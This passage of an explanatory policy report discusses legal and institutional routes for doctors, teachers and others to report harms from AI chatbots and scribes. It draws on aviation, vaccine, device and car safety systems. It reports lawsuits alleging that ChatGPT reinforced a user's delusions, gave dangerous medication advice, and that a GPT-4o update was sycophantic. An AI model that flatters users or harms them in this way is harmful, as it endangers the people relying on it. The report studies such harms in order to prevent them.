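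However, the company could refuse to answer the intermediary's questions, and the intermediary would hold a collection of secrets that might attract hackers and litigants. The intermediary also would not help lawyers, whose rules have no exception for public health. Schools would still need consent or de-identified records, except when sharing what teachers had seen for themselves.

A *statutory gateway* could go further. This is a law that lets certain people give defined information to a named body despite their duty of confidentiality. England and Wales already have one for health data. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lets ministers make regulations that allow the use of confidential patient information without consent, for example to register cases of cancer.

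After a death, coroners provide another possible route for disclosure. A coroner in England or Wales who finds a risk of further deaths must report it to someone with the power to act, who has 56 days to reply. In 2022, the coroner in the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of online material about self-harm, sent such a report to companies including Meta and Pinterest. A coroner could also send one to an AI company. In the US, doctors may give a coroner or medical examiner the information needed to determine a cause of death.

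A gateway for living patients should be narrow. If therapists could send whole conversations to a government database, patients would have good reason to stop mentioning chatbots, and some already leave out what the chatbot told them. A better law would cover coded reports of serious harm and require someone to tell the patient, unless that would be dangerous. It would also require the chatbot's company to search its logs and respond. It should probably exclude lawyers, because some of their clients are in dispute with the state, and a lawyer can usually warn others about a chatbot's bad legal advice without describing the client.

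## Who takes on legal risk when a report is made?

A report can follow every confidentiality rule and still be used as evidence in court, so doctors, hospitals and AI suppliers can all have a reason to prefer that nobody writes one. For example, an American hospital doctor might sign an AI scribe's note without noticing that it lists ten times the right dose, and a patient might take that dose and be injured. If the doctor reports the error, she may be admitting negligence. The hospital may have to give the patient's lawyers her report and any earlier ones like it. Once the scribe's supplier learns of the danger from the report, the next injured patient can argue that it should have acted.

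### What the reporter risks

A company could sue a reporter for defamation, but it has little chance of winning if the report was careful and went to the right body. English law and most US states recognise a *qualified privilege*, which protects statements made in good faith to someone with a proper interest in hearing them, even if the statements are wrong. The reporter can lose the privilege if she says something she knows is false. In England, a business must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. A reporter is much safer writing "My client stopped taking lithium two days after this reply" on a regulator's form than posting "this chatbot makes people psychotic" on social media.

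The doctor who signed the note has more reason to worry about her own mistake. Under a federal rule for medical devices (21 CFR 803.16), a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the staff caused the event, and whoever files it may deny that later. The rule doesn't keep the report from a jury, but a separate statute bars the parties to a private lawsuit from using device reports by hospitals, their staff and doctors who report voluntarily as evidence, unless the reporter knew the information was false. Neither protection applies to a report about ChatGPT or about a scribe that isn't legally a device.

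Discipline at work is another risk. British whistleblowing law protects workers from dismissal and other retaliation if they reasonably believe their report reveals a danger to health or safety and is in the public interest. They can tell their employer, a regulator on an official list, or the outside company mainly responsible for the danger. A social worker who writes to the supplier of her council's AI scribe may be protected, though she still can't include a family's confidential details.

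The law on child abuse offers the simplest protection. Every US state gives people who report suspected abuse in good faith immunity from civil and criminal liability, even if the suspicion proves wrong. In many states, the accused parent has to prove that the reporter acted in bad faith. The parent can still sue, but the immunity often lets a judge dismiss the case early. It covers only reports to the agencies that the law names, so it wouldn't cover a teacher's email to a chatbot company. A legislature could write a similar immunity for reports about AI in a few lines.

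### What the employer risks

Employers worry mostly about *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. If a hospital has forty reports of errors by its AI scribe, the lawyer for the next patient affected will want to know why the hospital kept using it.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American health care providers study their mistakes without creating such evidence. A hospital collects reports and analyses for a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed body that looks for patterns across many providers. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends to the organisation is generally privileged. With narrow exceptions, patients' lawyers can't obtain it, courts can't admit it and regulators can't demand it. The hospital also may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. The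 privilege doesn't cover the medical record, so the injured patient can still get the note with the wrong dose.

A patient safety organisation could discover that the same AI scribe drops the word "not" in twenty hospitals and warn its members. But the confidentiality that encourages hospitals to report also restricts whom they can tell. A provider may share privileged material with the FDA, or with a company that has to report to the FDA, if it concerns a product the FDA regulates. This exception mostly doesn't cover ordinary AI scribes and general-purpose chatbots. To warn others about these tools, a hospital could remove everything that identifies patients and staff, get permission from every provider the report identifies, or write a new report from the medical record. The new report would not be privileged, so the hospital's lawyers may advise against writing it.

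In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court also limited the privilege, holding that hospitals couldn't use it to withhold incident records that state law required them to keep. If a state made hospitals report AI errors, those reports might lose their protection too. Schools, councils and law firms have no similar privilege, because the Act covers only health care.

Employers can also be responsible for choosing the product. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, warns that an employer that offers its staff a mental health chatbot could face a negligence claim if the chatbot's responses are inadequate and someone is harmed. Ignoring staff complaints about the chatbot would strengthen that claim.

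### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The investigation showed how little information airlines and officials shared, and it led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA.

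The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, started its safety reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to someone else, and that August it agreed that the space agency NASA would receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone can report a hazard or a mistake, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details so that NASA's staff can ask for missing information. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete anything in the report that might identify the reporter or other parties. NASA tells the FAA about urgent hazards after removing the names, and it publishes its findings.

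Suppose that a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the report, and a federal regulation bars the agency from using it, or anything derived from it, to punish him. But air traffic controllers may have seen him on radar. The FAA can then still find that he broke the rules, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if four conditions hold:

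- he did it unintentionally
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that he is unfit to fly
- the FAA hasn't found him in violation in the previous five years
- he sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot reported in time. AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to get this waiver. This is useful because even a pilot who reports only to protect his licence still tells NASA about a confusing chart. But the number of reports also depends partly on how much pilots fear the FAA.

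The protection does not cover serious harm. NASA tells people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes, and it forwards any such reports to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it would not stop an injured passenger from suing.

### What an AI version would need

The aviation system would suit near misses with workplace AI tools quite well. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note with the wrong drug, but a pharmacist catches it before the patient takes any, is in much the same position as the pilot. A psychiatrist whose patient relapsed after talking to a chatbot at home is in a different position. She has broken no rule, so a waiver would not help her, and a serious injury would probably count as an accident, which the aviation system does not protect. A reporting system for AI would have to accept reports of serious harm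 and protect them another way, such as with a privilege like the one for patient safety organisations.

The promise not to punish would be harder to arrange than it is in aviation. The FAA licenses every American pilot, but separate state bodies license doctors, teachers, social workers and lawyers. Each body would have to agree, preferably by law, not to use the reports against the people who file them. The FAA can also correct many of the hazards that pilots describe, whereas a medical board can't change a chatbot. The body that received AI reports would therefore need a partner with power over AI companies.

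The operators would also have to adapt NASA's method of removing names. If they deleted the name of every party in a report, they might delete the chatbot's name, which investigators need most. They would have to keep the reporter's contact details for longer, since it can take weeks to get a patient's consent and a chat log. NASA's rule on conflicts of interest would need less adjustment. The staff of its reporting system are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and none may currently work for the FAA or an airline. The operators of an AI version could hire former nurses, teachers and solicitors who have no job at an AI company or a licensing body.

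A waiver must not leave the patient worse off either. The doctor should still have to correct the record and tell the patient what happened. In England and Wales, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, which makes that conversation a little easier.

### When a report becomes evidence against the company

A professional's report to an AI company is also dated evidence of what the company knew. A court may admit the report to show that the company had been warned, even if it wouldn't accept it as proof that the chatbot caused harm. If a therapist writes to a company in March about a chatbot's advice to stop taking lithium, someone injured by similar advice in June can rely on her letter, but someone injured in February can't.

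Lawyers call such a warning *notice*. How much it matters depends on the legal claim. The table below is a simplified summary of California law, which applies to many of the current cases.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How an earlier report can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm | It helps show that the company could foresee the harm |
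| Strict liability for a defective design | The product was less safe than ordinary users expect, or the design's risks outweighed its benefits | The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company knew |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger that was known or knowable at the time | It helps show that the danger was known |
| Punitive damages | The company acted with malice, which includes conscious disregard for people's safety | It may be the central evidence |
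| Misleading marketing | The company's claims were likely to mislead people | It can undermine a claim that the product is safe |

Under the negligence formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. A report can change the result by raising the estimated probability. Suppose a better safeguard costs $2 million and the harm would cost $50 million. If the company reasonably puts the probability at 1%, the expected loss is $0.5 million and it may not need the safeguard. If five similar reports raise a reasonable estimate to 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and the company does need it. Juries don't calculate like this, but they do ask what the company had heard.

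The complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed by the law firm Edelson PC, relies heavily on the claim that OpenAI had been warned about a dangerous user. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and helped him harass his former girlfriend with fake psychological reports about her. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company closed the account but restored it the next day. On 13 November the woman wrote to OpenAI, named the man, and asked it to ban him. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. She received threats over the following weeks, and police arrested him in January.

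OpenAI gives a different date. It said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). "The situation" may refer to the man's release from custody, which a court ordered that day. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a further hearing and to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs. The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that OpenAI was at fault. The woman had written her complaint without the logs, mostly from material the man had sent her.

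Even if the court accepts her dates, she would have to show that a ban in November would have made a difference. He might have opened another account, as the attacker did before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account eight months earlier and considered alerting the police, but didn't (Associated Press, 2026). Victims' families sued, and in September so did thirty more people who had been at the school, including teachers and a principal. Bond (2026) explains in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the new complaints allege public relations staff overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. OpenAI calls that false, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

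A company has a simpler legal defence if nobody warned it of the harm. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A lawsuit can also give a company notice of possible harm. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Whether or not they win, OpenAI has known since then that a family blames its product for a suicide, and families whose losses came later can cite that date in their own cases.

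Several newer suits concern medical advice. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, a man from Washington state says that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses before he was hospitalized. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If a neurologist had already written to warn OpenAI about another patient with a similar schedule, the letter could be important evidence in the parents' case.

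This might tempt a company not to invite reports at all. But a company can also be liable for dangers it should have discovered, which partly removes the temptation. The law also gives some protection to a company that responds. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or the company negligent, although California's own rule doesn't extend to strict liability. A company is probably in the worst position if it has a reporting form but nobody reads the reports. A law could make companies more willing to accept reports by stating that receiving one doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. It shouldn't stop courts from considering what a company knew, since that is one of the few reasons a company has to act on a report about a chatbot.

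### Where the cases stand

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service" in the lawsuits against it, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from claims over content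 that other people post, though it is doubtful that a chatbot's own words count as someone else's content.

The San Francisco court that coordinates the ChatGPT cases had twelve cases in February 2026 and approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. By December it had 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, describes families who still don't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge to pause or dismiss a separate suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, because of a parallel state case. The judge refused but did not rule on who was to blame.

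The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. Plaintiffs could use doctors' and teachers' reports in the same way, but the reports could also help OpenAI if it could show that it had acted on them.

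European law will be clearer for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The revised EU directive on defective products, which will apply to them, explicitly covers software and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage.

### Should professionals have to report?

A legal duty to report would protect professionals as well as burden them. A nurse whose manager would prefer her to keep quiet could answer that she is legally required to report. Confidentiality rules also tend to make exceptions for disclosures that the law requires.

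A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee complete data. Swedish law requires doctors to report serious drug reactions, but Bäckström and colleagues (2004) found that 86% of the serious reactions they identified in hospital records had not been reported. A doctor who recognises a reaction and doesn't report it is unlikely to be caught.

Stricter enforcement would encourage too many reports. If a therapist could be fined £5,000 for not reporting, and a report costs her £30 in time, she is financially better off reporting whenever the chance that she is required to is above 0.6%. American child protection agencies received about 4.3 million referrals in 2022 and screened out roughly half. Of the 3.1 million children whose cases they took further, they identified fewer than one in five as victims. Many of the other referrals were reasonable suspicions, but they still took up staff time and put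 families through investigations.

Compulsory reporting can also make people less willing to talk. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states before and after they required therapists to warn anyone a patient threatens, and estimated that the requirement raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one statistical study, and other differences between states could explain part of the result. A duty to report harm from chatbots could similarly discourage patients from mentioning it.

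The best arrangement is probably to require organisations to report serious harm from the AI tools they bought, and to let individuals choose whether to report. For example, a therapist who hears about a client's private chatbot use should be able to report it with the same immunity that a teacher has when she reports suspected abuse.

### Could a professional be liable for staying silent?

No general law in Britain or the United States requires a professional to report that a general-purpose chatbot harmed an adult client. If the same chatbot later injured a stranger, he would find it very hard to sue a professional who had not reported the earlier harm. He would have to show that the professional owed him a duty, and that a report would have led the company to fix the fault in time.

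A professional owes a duty to her own client. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient has stopped taking lithium on a chatbot's advice and does nothing to help the patient may be negligent, even if she reports the incident to OpenAI. Some American professionals also have duties to other people. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a student whom a patient had threatened and then killed, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Many states have adopted some version of that rule. A therapist's duty is the same whether or not the client uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

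Professionals who are legally required to report suspected child abuse and fail to do so can be prosecuted in nearly every US state, and sometimes sued. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), the California Supreme Court let a girl sue a doctor for failing to recognise and report that she was being abused. He had sent her home, where she was injured again.

Professional discipline is more likely in ordinary AI cases. A British doctor who ignores a dangerous fault in an AI medical device may have to explain herself to the General Medical Council, which requires doctors to report such incidents. An American lawyer who discovers that her filing cites an invented case must correct it with the court, even if that exposes her to a fine, but she has no similar duty to tell the company whose tool generated the citation.

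## Which parts of drug, device and product safety reporting work for AI?

If professionals reported harm from AI, someone would have to run the system that receives the reports. Governments already run such systems for drugs, vaccines, medical devices, household products and cars. Copying an entire system would probably fail, because each relies on facts about its products that may not be true of a chatbot. But individual features, such as an open reporting form, a batch number or the power to recall products, may be worth borrowing.

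### What the existing systems assume

Drug regulators can usually assume that a product stays the same. A tablet sold in May has the same contents as one sold in April, and a vaccine report can include a batch number in case one batch was faulty. A chatbot can change overnight under the same name. Even AI with a narrow medical purpose changes after approval. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices approved in the US had received software updates. AI scribes change too, but a hospital's contract can require the supplier to announce each new version.

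Regulators also assume that they can find the maker. A patient can usually name her chatbot, and a hospital knows who supplied its scribe, though they may not know whose model the product uses. A girl whose classmate made a sexual deepfake of her has only the picture. The image generator may be an *open-weight* model, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer can't see what people do with their copies.

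Exposure is in some ways easier to count for AI than for drugs. A chatbot company has a record of every message, while a drug maker doesn't know who took the tablets. But outsiders rarely see those records in useful detail. The supplier of an AI scribe can also count the notes it produces. Nobody can count the images that people make with a downloaded model, and the people at risk from them are mostly not the users.

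The injury should also be recognisable. An invented sentence in a scribe's note is easy to recognise if the recording still exists. A deepfake is obvious once someone finds it, although a school may struggle to prove it is fake. Harms from chatbots are the hardest to recognise, since psychosis, dependency and bad decisions were all common before chatbots existed.

Finally, somebody must be able to change or withdraw the product. A company can replace a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot update every copy of an open-weight model. For chatbots and scribes, the obstacle is mostly legal, because regulators often lack authority over them. American car regulators already treat faulty software as grounds for a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its driver assistance system, and sent out a software update as the remedy. The regulator later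 investigated whether the update had worked.

### Open reporting for vaccines

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system, VAERS, had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel disorder, in vaccinated infants. Eleven of them had fallen ill within a week of a dose. But doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the disorder's usual rate, 14 to 16 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose by coincidence.

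So chance alone could explain more reports than VAERS had received. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still recommended suspending the vaccine that month, partly because it knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Murphy and colleagues (2001) later compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who didn't. They found that the risk rose sharply in the two weeks after the first dose, and estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants.

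In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson used data from the same system, VAERS, to tell viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after COVID-19 vaccination, or about 30 a day. The figure was a count of reports, and American health care providers had to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever its cause. About 145 million Americans had received at least one dose by then. At the ordinary American death rate, more than 20,000 people in a group that size would die in a week.

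In both cases, there were fewer reports than would be expected by coincidence, so the totals couldn't show that RotaShield was safe or that the COVID-19 vaccines were harmful. The RotaShield reports were useful because they described one unusual condition, most cases began within days of a dose, and researchers then found a comparison group. Reports of "a death after using ChatGPT" would be much closer to Carlson's number, because a company with more than a billion users could expect thousands of them to die on an average day for unrelated reasons.

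A reporting system for AI should copy the open form but publish reports more carefully. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for reports on the products it regulates, replacing seven databases. The platform publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, which helps researchers and people like Carlson equally. The agency also keeps a public list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, of possible drug risks that its staff have identified from the reports. A body that collected AI reports could present a similar list first, with the status of each investigation, and put the raw counts after it.

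Small teams of specialists can discover harms from a few good reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that began in 1998. Its members investigate individual cases and have found reactions to cancer treatments and anticoagulants that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed. Their work led to FDA warnings and changes to drug labels. A psychiatrist, a teacher and an engineer who read twenty complete chat logs together might find more than an analyst with 2,000 short complaints.

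### AI devices in the American database

The FDA regulates medical devices that contain AI, so it has collected reports about AI for years. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports on such devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and an app that reads blood glucose, accounted for 594 of them. These counts don't show that the two were worse than other devices, because their makers may have reported more diligently and the database doesn't record how often people used them.

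Basic details were often missing. No report included the location of the event, 73% left out whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% had no date (compared with about 22%). A missing date is worse for AI, because the date may be the only clue to which version was in use.

The database also combines events and their possible causes. Two reports were classified as deaths, a category meant for deaths that the device may have caused, but neither family linked the death to the device. Another report described a heart scan analysis that wrongly found no problem. The maker filed it as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst. Separate boxes for what happened and what may have caused it would avoid this confusion.

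More boxes wouldn't help with some errors, because they are invisible in any one case. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The tool is badly wrong, but no doctor could report a malfunction, since an 80% chance leaves room for a healthy patient. They list several other problems that the forms can't capture:

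- performance that worsens when patients or local conditions change
- higher error rates for one group, such as older women
- very different results for two patients who are medically alike
- a tool so unhelpful that doctors quietly ignore it.

Similar problems could arise with a scribe that plays down women's symptoms or marking software that grades foreign pupils more harshly. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on changes to their training data and on where customers use the device, and compare results across groups. That schedule would suit a scanner but would be too slow for a chatbot, because OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a week.

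Reports of near misses are also rare. *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% involved actual harm and 4% were near misses. Most AI devices have no reports at all. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, all about 36 devices, or 5.2% of the devices it examined.

A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. They searched the American reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device, and found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some makers may have discovered the fault in their own tests, and a search by product name can miss reports. Makers had recalled 27%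 of the devices with a report or notice, compared with 2.7% of those without. That link is partly circular, because makers use safety notices to announce corrective action.

The forms fit software poorly. Among the FDA's device reports from June to October 2026, 13,293 have a code meaning that no appropriate term was available, compared with 10,231 coded as a computer software problem, according to openFDA, the agency's data service. These figures cover all devices, not just AI. Other countries offer less. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) looked at 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices contain AI. So a researcher who wants every report about AI first has to work out which products to look up, and some products have different names in different countries.

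### A simulated monitoring system in Britain

Some errors only appear across many cases, so detecting them requires monitoring. In March 2025, Britain's AI Airlock programme brought regulators, clinicians and companies together to discuss it. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a dashboard, made by the company Newton's Tree, that two NHS hospitals were trying out. The dashboard tracks the AI's outputs over time, how often clinicians agree with them, and whether the incoming data look unusual.

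Participants discussed what should trigger an investigation. One suggestion was a 5% departure from an agreed standard. Another was two thresholds, a low one for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. The dashboard can't show whether an error has occurred, so somebody still has to investigate each alert.

A hospital could adapt this for AI scribes fairly easily. Suppose doctors normally change 4% of the sentences in a scribe's drafts. If that rises to 7% in the week after an update, the supplier should look into it. A fall to 1% is harder to interpret, because the scribe may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. Comparing a few dozen notes with their recordings would show which.

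The dashboard could miss a slow decline that affects only one group, because hospitals often hold incomplete data on patients' backgrounds. Participants also pointed out that no expert checks a chatbot's answers. Someone using a chatbot alone won't correct its answers, so their agreement with it isn't evidence that it works well, and may even be the problem. Monitoring chatbots would require looking for signs of danger in the conversations, and hospitals don't have those conversations.

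### Counting injuries in chosen hospitals

The best way to measure how common a harm is may come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), run by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. NEISS uses a random sample of about 100 hospitals with emergency departments, drawn from hospitals grouped by size, with a separate group for children's hospitals. Trained coders read the emergency records and note every injury that involves a consumer product. If a hospital represents 50 similar hospitals, each of its cases counts as 50 in the national estimate.

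Nobody has to decide to send a report, so doctors' lack of time hardly matters. Choosing hospitals at random also avoids the main weakness of ordinary sentinel sites, which is that the clinics that volunteer may not be typical. But coders can only record products that appear in the notes, and doctors seldom mention chatbots. So the sampled hospitals would need to ask a standard question about AI in every psychiatric emergency.

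Suppose they did, and found 30 patients in a year whose delusions involved heavy chatbot use. If the 100 hospitals represent 5,000, the national estimate is 1,500 patients, give or take at least 500. The Commission treats an estimate as unstable if it rests on fewer than 20 actual cases. The estimate would not show whether chatbots caused the delusions, and calculating a rate per user would require the companies' data. But it would be far better than any national figure now available for chatbots.

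Schools could use the same method to count deepfake incidents, which surveys of pupils can't do. If a country has 4,000 secondary schools, it could choose 200 at random and pay a safeguarding lead in each to log every incident. If 15 of the 200 had at least one incident in a term, the national total would be about 300 schools with at least one, and probably between 150 and 450. The leads would also record the app whenever a pupil named it, which schools don't routinely do now.

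### Public complaints and duties on car makers

The same Commission runs SaferProducts.gov, a public database where consumers, health professionals and child care providers can file complaints about consumer products. The Commission normally sends each report to the maker within five working days and publishes it about ten working days later, with any comment from the maker. This timetable is worth copying for AI, because a therapist who used such a database to report to an AI company would know when the company had received her report, and other therapists could read any reply.

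Publishing reports can compromise patients' privacy and be unfair to companies. A therapist could publish only a version that doesn't identify the patient. Companies can also dispute a report's accuracy, as one did in 2012, when a federal judge stopped the Commission from publishing a report about its baby carrier. Because the cause is nearly always in doubt for AI, the public entry should probably contain only the product, the date, the type of harm and the company's reply.

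After tyre failures on Ford Explorers, the US Congress passed a law in 2000 that makes car makers regularly send the government information about deaths, injuries, complaints and possible defects. An AI company could regularly report its complaints, legal claims and user numbers to a regulator, which would then see a rise in complaints about one chatbot without waiting for a doctor to notice.

The data are only useful if someone follows them up. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2007 and again in 2010, American officials considered investigating airbag failures in those cars but decided against it. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, and a compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

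In 2021 the same regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares the 42 such crashes the regulator investigated between 2016 and 2021 with the 522 it recorded in less than two years after the order. The comparison exaggerates the order's effect, because an investigation takes much more work than a report and more of these cars were on the road in the later period. Still, companies clearly knew of many crashes that the regulator hadn't examined.

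Cars have sensors that detect a crash, but a chatbot company gets no similar signal when a user is hospitalized. A duty to report every serious injury would therefore mostly produce reports of injuries already in the news or in court. Requiring regular totals makes more sense, though someone would have to audit them. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study which found that the FDA had let some companies submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. This led to an undercount of at least 12,000 events, even though reporting has been compulsory for decades.

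### When there is nobody to notify

Nearly all these systems end by notifying the product's maker. That step fails if a pupil ran an open-weight image generator on his own computer, perhaps a version that a stranger had altered to remove its safeguards. The original developer can improve its next model but can't change the pupil's copy.

Computer security is a better example here than medicine. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they warn the organisations that run it as well as its author. According to Gailmard and colleagues, a pilot scheme at the US cybersecurity agency has warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. For an open-weight model, the equivalent would be to warn the websites that host it for download, the app stores that sell products based on it, and the companies that run it for customers. Most schoolchildren probably use an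 app or website instead of installing a model themselves. Warnings could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, though they wouldn't stop a determined person with a private copy.

For the same reason, a report about an open-weight model should go to other schools and clinics even if no company can act on it, so that they can at least learn what to look for.

### Proposals for AI

Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 American reporting systems to identify the decisions that designers of a similar system for AI would face. Designers must choose which events to cover, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. They must also set deadlines and decide on penalties and legal protection for reporters.

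On the first choice, Gailmard and colleagues want to start with a narrow list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, because too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. They would require AI developers to report these events and let everyone else report voluntarily. They recognise that a narrow list could direct scarce resources to speculative dangers instead of existing ones.

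That risk is real for frontline reporting, whose main advantage is that a nurse or teacher may notice a harm nobody has listed. Intussusception, for example, wasn't on any list of proven vaccine injuries in 1998. The sensible compromise is to give companies a narrow legal duty to report and professionals a broad, optional form. Gailmard and colleagues' plan allows for this, since it would accept voluntary reports of less severe harms.

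They would also send AI reports through existing agencies where possible, so reports of a faulty medical device would still go to the FDA. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a short version of their argument, adds that governments could build the system in stages without a new agency or massive spending. That is probably right for AI devices. But a psychiatrist whose patient talks to ChatGPT has no existing agency to report to, so some office would need a new mandate even if no new agency were created.

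Dixon and Frase propose combining three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others, and the public and journalists could report anything. They also want an independent board to investigate the worst cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Both ideas would help professionals, who can be the first to report a problem but seldom have the power to find its cause.

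Dixon and Frase's main evidence for compulsory reporting comes from New York hospitals. A compulsory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 from the state over a similar period. However, the voluntary system covered only events that caused death or severe harm, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Dixon and Frase also say the state's data led to new rules that helped cut operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a fall that small could easily be chance.

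In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) make a simpler proposal, a public register where health professionals, consumers and relatives can report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. They don't say who would run it or how companies would have to respond to the results. They also want regulators to treat general-purpose chatbots as high risk, like medical devices, and test them before release, but the register could be set up before that happens. The register should also be open to teachers, social workers and lawyers, whom the proposal leaves out.

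Hospitals could start on another proposal without any new law. In a *morbidity and mortality conference*, surgeons discuss cases that went badly, to learn from them and not to assign blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to AI. Staff preserve the prompt, the output and any logs, and a panel then classifies the case in four steps: what exposed the weakness, how the AI or the workflow created the risk, how it affected care, and what the hospital will change. Someone is responsible for making each change by a deadline.

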